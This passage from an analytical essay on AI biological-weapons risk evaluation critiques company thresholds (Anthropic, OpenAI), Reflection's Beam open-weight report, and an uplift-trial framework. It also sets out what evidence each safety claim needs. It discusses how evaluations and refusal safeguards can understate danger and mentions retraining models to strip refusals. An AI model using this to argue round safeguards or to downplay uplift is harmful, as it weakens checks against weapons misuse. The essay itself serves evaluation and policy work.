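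Both decisions fit the rule, because the safeguards were adjustable and their downsides were small compared with the possible harm. But "cannot rule out" is a loose standard, since it covers both a 3% chance of uplift and a 60% chance, which would justify very different measures. Outsiders also can't tell from it how sure a company would have to be before it took a more drastic step, such as cancelling a release.

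Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2, which is more demanding, if it could replace a rare specialist in developing new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept its existing biological safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.1.

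The CB-2 finding depends heavily on experts' ratings. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also lists an updated version of the threshold, so a difference between one year's determination and the next may reflect a change in either the model or the definition.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines its biological category as abilities that can reduce barriers to creating and using biological or chemical weapons. The framework has a High level and, above it, a Critical level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for High and Critical. SecureBio found no distinct step up in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities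 Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests.

Both companies' latest ratings therefore put their models above the level for helping people with modest training and below the level for the most serious risks. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons even though it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. The post recommends keeping the top thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, based on how much a model eases particular bottlenecks. That makes sense under the rule for acting, because expected harm rises gradually and light measures become worthwhile long before burdensome ones. More levels would also give companies more thresholds to dispute, so each level would need a stated test and response.

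### The Beam report and the choice of baseline

In November 2026 Reflection AI described its first open-weight model in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", the rating it gives when a model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

The benchmark results support that narrow conclusion fairly well. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models. Beam came eighth on two tests of general biology and joint third on virology questions. It came first on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, with 61%. But four other models scored at least 60%, and a test of 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points. Beam also refused 65% of high-risk requests, more than all but one of the others.

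Reflection also ran a paper trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open model, and each had five hours to write a laboratory plan. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. However, nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

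Reflection acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant, that one person can change the average in such a small trial, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't support that conclusion. The trial had no internet-only group, so it didn't measure uplift, and it was too small to rule out occasional successes. If one novice in ten could do as well with Beam as the best Kimi K3 user did, a group of ten would still have a 35% chance of including no such person.

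The comparison with other open models is relevant because L, in the rule for acting, is the harm that a decision adds. If an attacker can already download an equally helpful model, withholding Beam prevents very little harm. Reflection was also right to include strong competitors, because an attacker would choose the most helpful model available.

But the same reasoning can justify a long series of releases that together help attackers a great deal. If each new model is 5% more helpful to an attacker than the last, every developer can call its own contribution immaterial, even though the help grows by 63% over ten releases. Comparing each model with a baseline fixed at a past date would show the total increase.

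The baseline models may also already be dangerous. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the human experts on the pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48% against the experts' 31%. Those scores don't demonstrate uplift, but Beam's similarity to models that may be unsafe doesn't show that Beam is safe.

Beam may differ from its competitors in ways that the biological tests didn't measure. Reflection advertises that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many similar models, which could make private use cheaper, though probably not by enough to matter to someone asking a few hundred questions. The tests also left Beam's refusals in place. OpenAI's method, which is to retrain a model to be dangerous before testing it, would better show what people could do with the published weights.

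The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A single developer can't withdraw its competitors' models, so it can see what its choice will change by comparing its own model with theirs. A government that can influence many developers should also ask how much open models as a group add to what people can do with the internet alone. The Beam report provides useful evidence for the developer's decision but almost none for the government's.

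### The threshold framework of July 2026

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to set a common standard for uplift. Nemesys also helped Reflection build its scoring system. The framework defines in advance who takes part, which kinds of attack count, and how large an effect has to be. Participants have taken at least one relevant college course but haven't completed a relevant degree, and the scenarios involve attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

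In the study, some people wrote a plan with the model from the beginning, and others wrote one with the internet alone and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Uplift counts as material only if at least one measure of quality improves for both new and revised plans, and each improvement is statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. The framework also sets thresholds for whether the model gives expert-level instruction and how likely the plans are to work, and the researchers declare uplift only if a model exceeds every threshold.

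The biology results did not meet all of Amazon's thresholds. Experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as having expert-level instruction, above the 10% threshold, but the researchers found no material uplift, and the plans' estimated chances of success were too low. The radiological results did exceed the thresholds, so Amazon changed the model's training and filters, tested it again and found that it no longer exceeded them. This is a good example of a company setting a test beforehand and acting on the result.

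The design is better than most, but the thresholds make danger hard to detect. Ten percent of a scale from 0% to 100% is ten percentage points, so if AI raised a plan's estimated chance of causing mass casualties from 2% to 11%, the increase wouldn't count as material on that measure, even though the chance would be more than five times as high. Requiring two significant results also makes real effects easier to miss. If each comparison had 80% power and the two were independent, both would detect a real effect on a given measure only 64% of the time.

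The thresholds for success come from records of past plots. Of 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 23 led to its use, so the framework requires a 26% chance of delivery. None of the 89 caused 100 casualties, and the researchers based the 4% mass-casualty threshold on the four that caused at least ten. The framework therefore compares AI-assisted plans with known past plots, many of which may have been much simpler, rather than with what the same people could do without AI. A model could multiply a novice's chances several times and still leave them below both thresholds. Missing records of failed plots would also make the 26% too high.

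The expert panels also disagreed widely. The technical experts gave the average AI-assisted biology plan a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, and the experts on terrorist operations gave it 19.6%. The framework uses the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold, while the average of the two would be well above it. The technical experts may be the better judges of biology, and the plans would have missed the delivery threshold either way. But reporting the result only as "below threshold" leaves out the sevenfold difference between the panels' estimates.

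The framework also leaves out skilled people, on the grounds that they could already plan or carry out attacks without a model. Past weapons programmes contradict this, since Aum Shinrikyo's trained staff failed repeatedly and Soviet virologists needed years to learn weapons work. Anthropic also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive programmes, and the scientists in those programmes are not novices. The researchers acknowledge other limits, including that nobody carried out the plans and that the thresholds will need updating as models improve. Exceeding all of the thresholds would be strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but falling below them is only modest evidence that it is safe in the hands of novices.

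### Whether to wait for studies of real users

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that governments should resist making regulation their first response to the possible misuse of a new technology, because such rules often rest on fear and imagined vulnerabilities. She wants any regulation of AI to follow studies of what scientists can actually do with it, what problems they run into and how they solve them. She suggests that the US National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health could work with scientists on this.

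In the meantime, she wants governments to help more countries set up export controls and to add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Even an inspection that finds nothing can disrupt a programme, because the threat of discovery has led past programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy documents.

Luca Righetti, who helped to run Active Site's trial, argues instead in his post for METR that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using the filters early also gives developers time to fix faults and stop the filters from blocking harmless questions. He distinguishes the date when a developer should start building safeguards from the date when they have to work reliably, and wants developers to think in advance about which results would trigger the second.

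Righetti also proposes running large trials about every six months, and more often later. Each would test several models together and check whether the benchmarks that developers run between trials still predict what people can do. Two trials a year would cost about $4 million if each cost the same as Active Site's $1.9 million trial, which is little compared with the cost of the measures they could inform. He thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, since a team of four worked on Active Site's trial for more than a year. He recommends that a dedicated organisation run the trials, possibly with pooled funding from AI companies, and wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now.

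The two agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both want evidence from people using AI. She is writing about government regulation, while he is mainly writing about companies' own safeguards. They disagree about what should happen before that evidence is available.

Her best reply to Righetti is that precaution has drawbacks its supporters tend to overlook. Anthropic's 85% cut suggests that its earlier filter had blocked a lot of legitimate biology. Officials who start from worst cases may also spend money on the wrong barrier. She says this happened with several costly and ineffective biosecurity projects after the September 11 attacks. Export controls and inspections, by contrast, hinder a weapons programme whether or not it uses AI.

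Righetti could answer that studies of real users will always lag behind the models, as his own trial did. If a government or company waits for a finding before starting months of work on a safeguard, people will have had the dangerous model for most of a year. Watching honest scientists would also reveal little about people who work in secret or try to get past the safeguards. And a developer can loosen a filter that proves unnecessary, as Anthropic did.

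Righetti makes the stronger case for safeguards that are cheap and adjustable, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more persuasive in opposing broad laws that would be expensive and hard to repeal. Both arguments are harder to apply to open weights. Righetti says his schedule suits only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's advice to wait for evidence could mean allowing publication until someone demonstrates harm, or withholding the weights until someone demonstrates safety. Withholding them keeps more options open when a release would be irreversible.

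### Minimum evidence for each kind of claim

To show that AI helps, a trial has to rule out the possibility that AI has no effect, but a claim of safety requires ruling out every effect large enough to matter. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval therefore has to fall below a limit that the researchers set in advance. Active Site's result for the core laboratory sequence was consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate, so the trial can't show that AI less than doubles a novice's chances.

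Suppose AI makes no difference and 6.6% of novices succeed with or without it. A trial would then need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. Ruling out a 25% increase would take about 4,500 in each group. Laboratory trials alone are therefore unlikely ever to prove that a model gives novices no help, so anyone claiming that a model is safe needs other evidence too.

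The table gives a judgement of the least evidence that each claim needs before it can support the decision beside it.

| Claim | Decision it could support | Minimum evidence | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming models may give material uplift | Preparing safeguards | Scores close to those of experts, and rising, on several benchmarks | One alarming transcript |
| Nobody can rule out material uplift from this model | Switching on adjustable safeguards | High scores, with refusals off, on the skills that testers had relied on to rule it out | A high score on one saturated benchmark |
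| AI helps novices do laboratory work | A long delay, or very costly safeguards | A randomised wet-lab trial with a recent model, an internet-only group and 80% power for an effect named in advance | Benchmarks and paper trials |
| AI helps experts | Costly limits on professional users | Experts doing hard, matched tasks with and without AI, and graders who don't know which is which | Experts' impressions, or signs that many scientists use AI |
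| AI has made attacks materially more likely | A costly law that covers all developers | Independent evidence on several stages and on the actors who might attack | A count of attacks, or one company's misuse report |
| A new open-weight model adds little to existing ones | One developer's choice to publish when similar models are already public | Comparisons after retraining to remove refusals, with a baseline fixed at a past date as well as the newest models | A middling rank on benchmarks |
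| A closed model is safe enough with its safeguards | Public release with monitoring | Independent attempts to get past the safeguards, a quick way to tighten them, and a date for the next test | A high refusal rate on a fixed list of requests |
| A model is safe enough for anyone to download | Irreversible release | Worst-case tests after retraining and with the best tools, results for novices and experts that rule out a limit set in advance, and an outside review of the data | A null result, or similarity to other open models |
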